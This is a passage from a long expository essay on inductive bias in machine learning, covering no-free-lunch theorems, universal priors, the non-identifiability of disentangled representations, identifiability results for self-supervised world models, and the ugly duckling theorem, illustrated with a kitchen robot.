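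The guarantee also doesn't determine which list to start with. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. We learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and we want to know what it does to 0. Most people would guess 0, because the formula x fits. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits too, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it turns 0 into 9. Each formula belongs to a family of 361 similar ones. Both families are small enough to give some protection against a lucky fit, but each does badly if the true function belongs to the other.

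Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that the choice of a model depends on the problem. They follow philosophers who argue that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that no single assumption, such as "nature is uniform", has to support them all. They accept that each local assumption needs its own justification, which may rest on further assumptions. But justifying local assumptions is closer to how people argue in practice than justifying a universal one. A roboticist who assumes that a mug keeps its shape when it moves can defend that assumption without defending induction in general.

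### Simplicity and universal priors

Other researchers hope that one bias, a preference for simple hypotheses, would work almost everywhere. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, observed that an equal average over all datasets is almost entirely an average over data without structure. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets compress far better than this. They also found that networks designed for images could compress the labels of tables about subjects such as airline delays, and that language models favoured simple number sequences even before training.

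These findings explain why one kind of network can succeed at many tasks, but the explanation relies on past success. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past success cannot be the original source of a bias. A learner that has seen the complete solutions to many earlier problems still cannot rule out any solution to the next one. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from numbers to numbers, and every possible function is equally common. Each day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. After three days, the survivors do no better on a new number than their ancestors would have. Selection helps only if some functions were already more common than others in the original population.

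Ebtekar and colleagues therefore start from a universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives weight to every possible program and halves the weight for each extra bit of length. A learner with this prior predicts by combining the predictions of all the programs that fit the data so far. Its loss on each outcome is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave that outcome, so an outcome given probability 1/8 adds 3 bits. If a program has weight w, the learner's total loss never exceeds that program's by more than log₂(1/w) bits, however long the data run. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the universal prior is an ideal for real learners to approximate.

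### How much does the language matter?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language the rule "every emerald is green" takes 10 bits and "every emerald is grue" takes 30, because the second rule has to refer to a clock. In a language with grue and bleen as its basic words, the lengths could be reversed. Between these two rules, the first language favours green by about a million to one, and the second favours grue by the same margin. Observing a thousand green emeralds doesn't change either ratio, because both rules predicted all of them.

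The first new stone after midnight shows which prediction was right. If it is green, the learner with the grue language incurs a loss of about 20 bits and makes no further mistakes of this kind. That loss is negligible over a million stones, but anyone who relied on this learner for the first stone after midnight got a confident wrong answer.

Defenders of universal priors emphasise the long run. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the standard result that any two universal priors assign probabilities within a constant factor of each other, however long the data. Researchers in the field therefore treat the choice of language as largely unimportant. They count a prediction as the theory's only if it holds for every universal language, and by that standard the theory makes no prediction about the first stone after midnight.

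Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the result depends on the order in which we make the choices. For any two fixed languages, the difference per observation shrinks towards zero as we collect more data, but for fixed data, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing the languages afterwards. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, spreads the prior over all universal languages, though someone still has to choose how much weight each language gets, and proves a similar bound for whole datasets. If the true source of the data has a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits. For a million items, that is a thousandth of a bit per item, but for ten items it is 100 bits per item, which is too weak a bound to be useful.

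A robot with one goal photograph is in the second of these situations, since its data are fixed and very few. Long-run guarantees help it little, and whether "this mug" or "a white round thing" is the simpler condition may depend on the language it uses to describe kitchens.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on language, and propose favouring accessible programs instead. A program is accessible if a short command can produce or find it, given all the information and software the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this learner only if the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. The choice of a basic language then matters much less, because the learner can look up any other language it has access to. But its predictions now depend on the information it has, which they note is largely determined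 by engineers in the case of an AI system. Like Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, this makes the answer depend on history. They claim that no realistic alternative will do much better than their learner, but not that their learner will predict correctly.

### A bias can be a bet about facts

None of these replies removes the need for a bias, but the bias may simply be a belief about how the world works. In Neth's example, if we pick emeralds at random and a stone's colour does not depend on when someone examines it, the order of the colours should not affect the probability of a sequence. The prior that favours grue breaks this rule once there are three stones. Here grue means green for the first stone examined and blue for later ones. The prior gives green-blue-blue a probability of 1/4 but blue-blue-green only 1/12, which is a reason to reject it whichever colour words we grew up with.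 Neth adds that a committed subjectivist could still say that people who favour grue just reason differently, and that there is no objective reason to prefer either way of reasoning. But the belief about sampling is about emeralds and the people who dig them up, and it can be true or false.

Wolpert also treats priors as open to factual criticism. He rejects the prior that makes every number of green stones equally likely (Schurz favours a general form of it), arguing that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. Those experiments can persuade only someone who already expects new experiments to resemble old ones, so evidence and logic alone do not settle the matter. But an assumption can be unprovable without being a judgement about what is good, important or wanted. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) similarly argues that universal priors'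 supposed bias towards simplicity is really a specific assumption about what computation can achieve, and that it does not justify preferring simple hypotheses in general.

In the kitchen example, the two missing labels could record whether the mug will fall when someone bumps the table, or whether its owner will be satisfied. A bias about falling mugs is an assumption about physics, while one about the owner's satisfaction is at least an assumption about what someone wants, and may also involve a value judgement. In both cases there are four possible completions, and the robot averages one correct answer out of two across them. The theorems therefore prove that the robot needs a bias, but not that the bias must include a value judgement.

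## Why can unlabelled images not reveal their own factors?

The learners in the no-free-lunch theorems receive labelled examples, while encoders such as LeWorldModel's learn without them. If an encoder could identify the factors of variation behind a large enough collection of images from the images alone, it could learn a disentangled representation, which is a latent in which each coordinate follows one factor and no other. If one coordinate followed the mug's position and another the brightness of the light, the mug's owner could choose a weight for each, and set the weight on brightness to zero if the light didn't matter.

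Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a learner cannot identify such a latent from images alone. For any set of independent factors, there is a second set, made by thoroughly mixing the first, that would have produced the same images equally often.

### The theorem and its construction

The theorem treats an image as the product of two steps. Nature, or a graphics program, first draws a random value for each factor and then renders a picture from those values. The learner sees only the pictures. The theorem assumes two or more factors that are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. In symbols, their joint probability density is p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the range of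 the factors to itself, with two properties:

- Every new coordinate depends on every old one. The derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ differs from zero for all i and j, except perhaps at points that have probability zero in total.
- The new factors f(z) have exactly the same distribution as the old factors z.

Since f is one-to-one, a second renderer could take f(z), work out z and draw the same picture as the first. Suppose a learner finds a latent that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. If the real factors had been f(z), the learner would have seen the same pictures and produced the same latent, which mixes all the factors in f(z). So the learner fails in at least one of the two cases. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, adds that this remains true with infinite data, whereas even simple methods that learn from labels would then reach the right answer.

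The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its rank, meaning the share of cases with a lower value. The ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank with the number that has this rank in a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Rotate or reflect the resulting cloud of points so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
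4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each new coordinate has the range and distribution of an original factor.

If g stands for step 1, h for step 2 and A for the rotation or reflection, then f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))). The third step works because the cloud is round: its density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + … + z_d²)/2), which depends only on a point's distance from the centre, and rotating or reflecting the cloud doesn't change that distance. For any number of factors, the proof uses the reflection A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v has length 1, its first entry is √α and its other entries are all equal. Each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different A without zeros, which produces the infinite family. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls maps of this kind "rotated-Gaussian".

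The factors need not follow a bell curve. Suppose a mug is equally likely to stand anywhere on a shelf 100 centimetres long, and a lamp's dial is equally likely to point anywhere from 0 to 100. In one photograph, the mug is at 50 and the dial at 90. Their ranks are 0.5 and 0.9, which become 0 and 1.28 on the bell curve. Rotating by 45 degrees gives −0.91 and 0.91, and converting back to the 0-to-100 scale gives 18 and 82. Sliding the mug to 70 without touching the lamp changes both new coordinates, to 30 and 90. Yet over many photographs, each new coordinate spreads evenly from 0 to 100 and is independent of the other, just like the mug's position and the dial.

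Statisticians had long known of this difficulty. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces it to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. From any two quantities, we can compute a third that is independent of the first. For instance, if we rank each person's weight among people of the same height, the rank is independent of height. But we could also start from some mixture of height and weight and compute a quantity independent of that mixture, so independence does not determine which quantity to start from. Hyvärinen and Pajunen developed the point for machine learning in 1999. According to Locatello, the newer theorem goes further because it allows randomness in the rendering, covers images with many more numbers than there are factors, and shows explicitly that the rival factors are completely mixed.

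### Position and brightness

The case of two standard normal factors is the easiest to follow. Let z₁ be the mug's position and z₂ the brightness of the light, each in standard deviations from its average. Steps 1, 2 and 4 now cancel out, and f is just the rotation. For 45 degrees it gives

a = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  and  b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Since a² + b² = z₁² + z₂², the density is unchanged, and a and b are again independent standard normal factors. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same mixture for position and colour, and points out that no test of the latents' distribution can detect it.

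We may feel that a and b are artificial because each is a mixture of two real things. But the equations also run the other way:

z₁ = (a + b)/√2  and  z₂ = (b − a)/√2

For someone who starts from a and b, position and brightness are the mixtures. Likewise, Goodman's speaker of grue and bleen has to mention a time to define "green". One can answer that people push mugs without touching lamps, but to change a while keeping b fixed, they must move the mug and adjust the lamp together. Evidence can support this fact about kitchens, but unordered photographs don't contain that evidence, because they show only how often each combination of position and brightness occurs.

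For some purposes the rotation does no harm, because it preserves every latent distance. If two situations differ by Δz₁ and Δz₂, then (Δa)² + (Δb)² = (Δz₁)² + (Δz₂)². A planner that weights all coordinates equally will therefore rank its plans the same way with either encoder. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that if a rotation does not affect the costs, the best plan in rotated latents has the same actions and total cost as the best plan in the true factors.

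The choice of factors matters once somebody ignores a coordinate or changes its weight. Suppose the owner doesn't care about the light, so an engineer keeps only one coordinate in the latent distance. With the original factors, keeping z₁ gives a penalty of (position error)². With the rotated factors, keeping coordinate a gives a penalty of (position error − brightness error)²/2.

| Plan | Position error | Brightness error | Penalty from z₁ alone | Penalty from a alone |
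|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the mug far from its place in light that is too bright | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Puts the mug in its place in light that is slightly too bright | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A planner that uses a alone picks the first plan. A planner that uses b alone fails in the same way when the two errors have opposite signs. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left and keep a nearby knife still. If one coordinate mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

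The rotation has destroyed no information, so the engineer could correct the distance by using (Δa + Δb)²/2, which equals the squared position error. But to write this formula, the engineer has to know the angle of the rotation, which unlabelled images cannot reveal because their distribution is the same for every angle.

### A twist that changes which outcome is nearer

A rotation turns the whole cloud by one angle. We can also turn each point by an angle of its own, equal to π times its distance from the centre. If r is that distance, then

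f₁ = z₁ cos(πr) − z₂ sin(πr)  and  f₂ = z₁ sin(πr) + z₂ cos(πr)

A point at distance 0.5 turns through 90 degrees and a point at distance 1 through 180. The cloud still looks the same because it is made up of thin rings, with points spread evenly around each one. Each ring turns as a rigid whole, so no part of the cloud becomes denser or thinner. Turning every ring back undoes the map. The new coordinates are therefore also independent standard normal factors, and they produce the same images with the same frequency.

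This time the distances change. The goal is (1, 0), which means the mug is one standard deviation to the right and the light is at its average. The table gives straight-line distances, which are the square roots of the latent distances and rank outcomes in the same order.

| Situation | Original latent | Twisted latent | Original distance to goal | Twisted distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
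| Goal | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mug halfway there, light exactly right | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Mug closer to its place, light too bright | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With the original latents, a robot prefers the mug halfway to its place in the right light, but with the twisted latents it prefers the mug closer to its place in light that is too bright. Both encoders preserve everything about position and brightness, and the robot uses all the coordinates with the same weights in each case. Counting all coordinates equally is therefore not a neutral rule, because the outcome it favours depends on which encoder we use.

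LeWorldModel's second training term, which favours a round, bell-shaped cloud of latents, gives the twisted and untwisted latents the same score. The other term, which rewards accurate prediction, may well favour the untwisted ones because they are easier to predict. If so, the preference comes from the order of the frames and the record of the robot's actions, which a set of separate images lacks.

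Similar twists exist for other distributions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes one for factors spread evenly over a square or cube, and credits it to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. It rotates each point around a chosen centre by an angle that depends on the point's distance from that centre, and leaves points beyond a certain distance fixed. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) uses a comparable map inside a disc. We can apply twists around different centres one after another, so there are very many alternatives.

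Buchholz and colleagues compare this freedom with the mechanics of solids and fluids. A rigid solid can only shift and turn, but we can stir a fluid into almost any arrangement without compressing it. Volume-preserving maps are like this stirring. In three or more dimensions, such a map can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other list of the same length. If the factors are spread evenly over their range and the map keeps them within it, their distribution doesn't change. An encoder could then have exactly the right distribution and still rank a finite list of outcomes in any order.

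### An experiment with twelve thousand models

In practice, encoders come from particular training methods, and one of these might happen to favour the right factors. Locatello and colleagues tested the leading methods of 2019, all variants of the variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder has one network that compresses an image into a latent and another that rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the latents close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. Each variant also encourages disentanglement, for instance by penalising statistical dependence between coordinates.

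The researchers trained 12,600 models, using six methods, six strengths of this pressure and seven collections of images, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. All the models had the same network design and latents of ten numbers. The collections contained cars, toys and simple shapes. Three were new variants of the simplest collection, including one with backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

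Because the researchers knew the factors behind every image, they could score each model's disentanglement, which they did in six ways. For one score, they used batches of 64 images that shared the value of one factor and differed in everything else. They found the coordinate that varied least within each batch and measured how reliably it revealed which factor the images shared.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. In many cases a good seed with a bad setting beat a bad seed with a good setting.

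The influence of the seed would matter less if people could recognise a good model without labels. The researchers first tried quantities measurable without labels, such as the error in rebuilding the images, and found no clear link between these and disentanglement. They then used labels to find the method and strength that scored best in one case, and compared a model with those settings to a randomly chosen model in another case. When only the seed changed, the model with the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different collection of images, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was also different.

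*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, covers more than 14,000 models and adds photographs of a real robot arm. It reaches the same conclusion about choosing models and also finds that the scores can conflict. Two models that looked about equally disentangled to the researchers received 0.66 and 0.33 on one score, but 0.77 and 0.94 on another. So even people who know all the factors can disagree about which latent separates them better.

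These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used small networks and mostly synthetic images with independent factors, and tested only six strengths for each method. The percentages don't apply to V-JEPA 2 or LeWorldModel, which learn in other ways. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiments, but they do show that the biases built into six popular methods did not reliably lead to the right factors, even on simple images designed for the purpose.

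### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers every possible way of turning independent factors into images, including ways that never occur in nature. Real scenes have more structure, and a learner whose inductive bias suits that structure may find the right factors without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* acknowledges that some models may naturally settle on the true factors instead of their mixtures. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that the factors can be recovered under an added assumption about how they act on an image.

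Simon and colleagues use a ball on a field to show why some such assumption is needed. We can give the ball's position by two coordinates along the sides, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the coordinates are independent but the distance and direction are not, so a learner that assumes independence can reject the second description. But it cannot reject a description that mixes the coordinates into two new numbers that are also independent. If the ball is more likely to be in some areas than others, the factors in all these descriptions may be dependent, and assuming independence no longer helps. Locatello and colleagues' proof covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

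A few labels can also make up for what the images lack. In later experiments, Locatello and others found that labelling 0.01% to 0.5% of the images was enough to train disentangled models and to pick out the good ones. For a collection of 100,000 images, that means 10 to 500 labels, which could be somewhat imprecise.

But someone has to decide what to label. This is easy for synthetic images, because each factor is a setting in the program that drew them. *What We Don't C* (2025) notes that researchers typically rely on knowing these factors to check the results of even those methods that learn without labels. Photographs of a real kitchen have no such program behind them, so the people who label them must choose whether to record the direction of a mug's handle, the pattern on its side or only its position.

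## Which assumptions recover the true factors?

Locatello and colleagues' theorem concerns separate images in no particular order. A robot usually has more to learn from, because its video shows frames in sequence and its log records the actions between them. This extra evidence can make the factors identifiable. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* explains identifiability as meaning that, under certain assumptions, a model learned from observations should match the truth up to well-defined ambiguities, such as the order of the factors.

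Successive frames help because most things in a scene change little from one moment to the next. The twisted latents turn each combination of mug position and brightness by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Suppose brightness stays at its average while the mug drifts from 1 to 1.1 standard deviations to the right. The original latents move 0.1, from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), while the twisted latents move 0.34, from (−1, 0) to (−1.05, −0.34). Over many pairs of successive frames, the twisted latents change more than the original ones.

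### Factors that follow a bell curve

Klindt and colleagues turned this idea into a set of theorems in May 2026. Their main result assumes a world with three properties:

- The factors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution.
- Every image has a partner, such as a later frame. If a factor has the value z in the first image, its value in the partner is z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η. Here η is a fresh random number from the same bell curve, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every factor.
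- Some unknown process turns the factors into an image without losing any of them, so an encoder could in principle work them out again.

The theorems concern LeJEPA, a training method from 2025 on which LeWorldModel builds. It has two objectives. One pulls the latents of paired images together, and the other pushes the latents as a whole towards a standard bell-shaped cloud. If there are N factors and N coordinates, and cᵢ is the correlation of coordinate i between paired images, the average squared distance between partners is

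2N − 2(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

Since the bell-shaped cloud fixes the spread of every coordinate, the encoder can reduce this distance only by raising the correlations.

Any nonlinear distortion lowers them. A coordinate that follows one factor in a straight line has correlation ρ between partners. One that follows the factor's square has correlation ρ², and a suitable cubic curve has ρ³. We can split any coordinate into a straight part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and its correlation is then

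c = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

where each w is that part's share of the coordinate's variance. With ρ = 0.95, a straight coordinate scores 0.95. A coordinate that is 80% straight and 20% cubic scores only 0.931.

It follows that the average squared distance between partners is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that an encoder reaches this minimum only if its latent is a rotation or reflection of the true factors (Theorem 1). This rules out the twist but not the 45-degree mixture of position and brightness, which is a rotation. Klindt and colleagues checked the reasoning in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, taking some standard lemmas as given.

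Theorem 2 covers a wider class of worlds, where the factors are still independent and their distribution stays the same over time, but each factor can change by any predictable amount plus independent noise. Within this class, only normally distributed factors guarantee that the best-aligned latents are linear functions of the true factors.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose a mug drifts in small random steps along a shelf 100 centimetres long, turns back at the ends, and is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The best-aligned coordinate then follows the curve −cos(πx/100), where x is the position in centimetres. This coordinate rises along the whole shelf, but faster in the middle than near the ends. A move from 45 to 55 centimetres adds about 41 times as much to the squared latent distance as a move from 0 to 10.

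Theorem 3 allows for imperfect training. Let δ be the amount by which the distance between partners exceeds its minimum, and ε the amount by which the latents' spread and correlations depart from the ideal. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation of the true factors lies within an average squared error of

D + (ε + D)²

of the latents. If ρ is 0.95, δ is 0.0095 and ε is 0, the bound is 0.11, while each factor has a variance of 1. Klindt and colleagues cite this result when they discuss assumptions that may fail in practice. But the theorem still assumes normally distributed factors, so it covers an encoder that falls short of the optimum, not a world of a different kind.

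The experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. Klindt and colleagues measured recovery as the share of variation in the true factors that a linear formula can predict from the latents. With two factors, the encoder undid four distortions, including the twist. With up to 2,048 factors, the score stayed above 0.999. At 4,096 factors it fell to 0.66 when each training step used 256 examples, but raising this to 1,024 examples brought it back to 0.999. In these larger tests, a random network scrambled the factors, and the encoder's design matched that network's. The tests therefore show that training finds the solution when the encoder can express it, but it is less certain that an encoder can do so for photographs.

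Recovering the true factors also depends on how many coordinates the encoder has. When Klindt and colleagues gave it fewer coordinates than there were factors, it kept as many dimensions of the true factors as it had room for and dropped the rest. We don't yet know what determines which dimensions it keeps.

### A robot arm that moves with a purpose

The same researchers used images of a simulated arm with two joints, a shoulder and a wrist. In one condition, they drew the joint angles from a bell curve, as the theory requires, and a linear formula recovered the angles with a score of 0.95. In the other, the angles came from 10,000 recordings of an arm controlled by a trained policy, a rule for choosing actions. The camera view and the training method were the same in both conditions.

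The table gives results for three of the seven tested gaps between paired frames. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Frames between partners | Shoulder angle from latents | Wrist angle from latents | Latents from both angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

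The last column trends in the opposite direction from the others and is the only one that never exceeds 0.5. With frames eight apart, both angles are fairly easy to read from the latents, but the latents also contain much that isn't a linear function of the angles. With adjacent frames, the encoder captures the shoulder angle but misses the wrist angle almost completely.

The policy caused much of this, because it kept the wrist near two positions and the two joints changed at different speeds. Klindt and colleagues note that several assumptions failed at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. They also tested every encoder on arm poses drawn from the bell curve, which put the encoders trained on the policy's recordings at a further disadvantage.

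Which factors an encoder captures can depend on how fast they change. The theory requires the fastest factor to change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Suppose a kitchen's brightness has a correlation of 0.99 between partners and the mug's position has a correlation of 0.95. The square of the brightness then has a correlation of 0.98, still higher than the mug's. An encoder with two coordinates can therefore align its latents better by recording brightness and its square than by recording brightness and the mug's position. When Klindt and colleagues tried factors with unequal speeds, the encoder made this kind of substitution.

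How the data are collected therefore helps determine the latent. An encoder trained on recordings of an arm reaching for targets may miss the wrist, while one trained on random movements of both joints captures both. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles an even random walk.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, reach a similar conclusion about systems that also record actions. Their condition for recovering the factors depends on the policy as well as the physics, and they show that a policy can hide the effect of the actions. Suppose a mug is z centimetres from its place and the robot always pushes it halfway back, so that its action is a = −0.5z. In the recordings, the next position is always 0.5z. This fits a model in which the mug stays where it is unless pushed (next position = z + a), but it fits equally well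 a model in which the next position is −a, wherever the mug was before. If the mug is at 2 and the robot tries a push of +1, the first model predicts 3 and the second predicts −1.

Some randomness in the robot's actions removes the ambiguity, but if there is only a little, the model can be much less accurate on a broader range of actions. If the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1, the model's error on actions with a standard deviation of 1 can be 100 times its error on the recorded ones. A roboticist can partly check how random the actions were by measuring how much they varied in similar situations in the log.

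### Factors that go round in circles

A bell curve suits a position that can vary without limit in either direction, but the angle of a mug's handle returns to its starting point after a full turn. Two such angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the directions from which a camera can view an object form a sphere.

Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues extended the theory to such shapes in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (September 2026). They proved that if the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and move along it in small random steps, then training the latents to spread evenly over a sphere recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. So the bell curve is the only suitable distribution for the class of worlds that Theorem 2 covers, but not for every world. Recovery requires that the coordinates of the true factors be the slowest-changing quantities in the scene and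 that the latents have the same shape as the factors.

They tested three worlds with three target shapes for the latents. The scores measure how well a linear formula recovers the true factors.

| True factors | Bell-shaped target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a robot on a plane | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Direction from which a camera views an object | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
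| Two joint angles of an arm | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The 0.996 comes from the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged about 0.6, which the researchers attribute to training that got stuck. The bell-shaped target was also at a disadvantage because its latents had only two coordinates, while a sphere needs three and a torus, as represented in these tests, needs four. In a test with 128-dimensional factors, extra coordinates raised the bell-shaped target's score only from 0.75 to 0.79, while the matching shape reached 0.97.

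The arm in the last row is the simulated model that Klindt and colleagues used. A bell-shaped target worked well when they drew the arm's angles from a bell curve, but it failed when Nicollier and colleagues spread the angles evenly around full circles. The right shape depends on how somebody moves the arm as well as on how its joints work. Nicollier and colleagues write that choosing a target for an unknown world amounts to "selecting an inductive bias".

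Other theorems make assumptions about something other than the factors' distribution. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) train an encoder together with a network that predicts the next latent from earlier ones, and assume that the prediction errors follow a bell curve. The best latent then matches the true factors, up to shifting, rotating and evenly stretching or slanting the space, if three conditions hold: the factors also move by a predictable amount plus bell-shaped noise, the encoder loses no information, and the predictions cover the whole range of latents. In a simulation of a moving dot, the method recovered the dot's position with a score of 0.94.

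We can check whether a trained model's errors follow a bell curve. If no encoder produces such errors, either the assumption is false or the training has failed. If one does, we have found a description of the scene in which the errors are bell-shaped, but this doesn't prove that the true factors have that property.

### From a rotation to individual factors

A rotation can still mix the mug's position and the light's brightness in every coordinate. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues presented DSReg, a method that removes this remaining mixing without labels. It uses each factor's "footprint", their term for the set of observed variables the factor can affect.

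Suppose an image has 100 pixels. The mug can move only within a region of 20 of them, while the lamp affects all 100, so the two factors have 120 links to pixels in total. If we rotate the latent by 45 degrees, each new coordinate affects all 100 pixels, which makes 200 links. Zheng and colleagues proved that the rotation with the fewest links recovers each factor, up to its sign and the order of the coordinates. The proof assumes that no two factors affect exactly the same pixels and that the effects of different factors do not cancel out. As a practical substitute for counting links, DSReg estimates how the pixels respond to small changes in the latent and searches for the rotation with the weakest total response.

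In tests with encoders trained on simulated scenes, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the correct labels. As the theory predicts, it could not separate two factors with identical footprints from each other, though it could separate the pair from the other factors. The method starts from a latent that is already correct up to a rotation, so it also relies on the assumption of a bell curve. Nobody has yet tested it on a physical robot.

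When footprints coincide, several rotations have equally few links, so researchers get some warning from the observations. But the footprints depend on which observed variables the researchers use. If the mug can appear anywhere in the picture, its position may affect every pixel at one time or another, just as the lamp does. The two footprints would then be the same in raw pixels, and DSReg would need another description of the image to tell the two factors apart.

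Actions can also help separate the factors, without requiring a bell curve. A log of actions can record people pushing the mug without touching the lamp. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) proved in *I Act Therefore I Am* that 2d + 1 actions can be enough to identify each of d factors, so the mug's position and the brightness would take five. The order of the factors remains undetermined, and each factor's scale is recovered only up to a reversible distortion, which may stretch some parts of its range more than others. The actions must differ enough in how they alter the way the factors change, and each image must show the complete situation.

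In the simulations, the average correlation between learned coordinates and true factors rose from 0.857 with five kinds of action to 0.959 with fifty. Removing progressively more of the observed data lowered the correlation to 0.53. This matters for ordinary photographs, which leave out properties such as a mug's weight. Engineers can't easily verify directly that the actions differ enough, because the condition refers to the true factors, but they can add new kinds of action and see whether the learned coordinates stabilize.

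### Can observations confirm the assumptions?

Klindt and colleagues accept that whether real factors follow a bell curve is "unknowable from observations alone". They suggest that we might expect one because the factors that matter for a task often add up many small influences, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. They describe this as an argument rather than evidence. The arm they studied is a counterexample, since its wrist spent most of its time near two positions.

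But observations can count against the assumption. If the Gaussian assumption is true, some encoder will produce a bell-shaped cloud of latents and also bring partners as close together as Theorem 1 allows. Nicollier and colleagues found that recovery was high only when both training objectives came close to their ideal values, which can be checked without labels. Researchers running a simulation know the ideal value because they set the correlation between partners, but in a real kitchen somebody has to estimate it. A poor result there could mean either that the assumption is false or that the training got stuck.

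A good result does not prove that the latent contains the world's real factors. Someone could insist that the twisted coordinates are the real ones and that position and brightness are complicated functions of them, and no image would contradict this. But unlike green and grue in Goodman's argument, the two descriptions are not symmetric. We can calculate how strongly each pair's values correlate from one frame to the next, and we will get the same numbers whichever pair we start from. In a kitchen that fits the assumptions, position and brightness score higher than the twisted coordinates. Preferring the higher-scoring description is still an inductive bias, but it rests on a measurable difference.

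The assumptions behind these theorems concern how factors vary, how fast they change, which parts of an image they affect and how they respond to actions. Each may be true of a particular kitchen or robot, and none is a judgement about what is good, important or wanted. The evidence that they hold outside simulations is thin. Klindt and colleagues used a linear formula to predict, from LeJEPA's latents, factors that people had annotated in ordinary photographs. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the assumptions hold, though, the factors are not an arbitrary product of the encoder, and engineers who disagree about which factors a scene contains can settle much of their disagreement by recording more video and trying more actions.

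## Does knowing the true factors settle which differences count?

Suppose engineers have recorded enough video and tried enough actions to recover the real factors of a kitchen. One coordinate of the robot's latent now tracks the mug's position and another tracks the lamp's brightness, so the robot can accurately represent how any outcome differs from the goal image. Its planner still has to rank outcomes that differ from the goal in different ways, such as one with the mug slightly out of place and one with the lamp at the wrong brightness. A natural idea is to prefer the outcome more similar to the goal, where two things are similar if they have a lot in common.

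### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting shared properties cannot rank things by similarity unless some properties count for more than others. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by a simple count an ugly duckling is exactly as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

An example with four images shows why. The mug is on the plate or on the floor, and the lamp is bright or dim, with one image for each combination. The goal is the image with the mug on the plate and the lamp bright. We can treat a property as the class of images that have it, so having the mug on the plate is a class of two images. Each of the four images is either in a given class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible classes.

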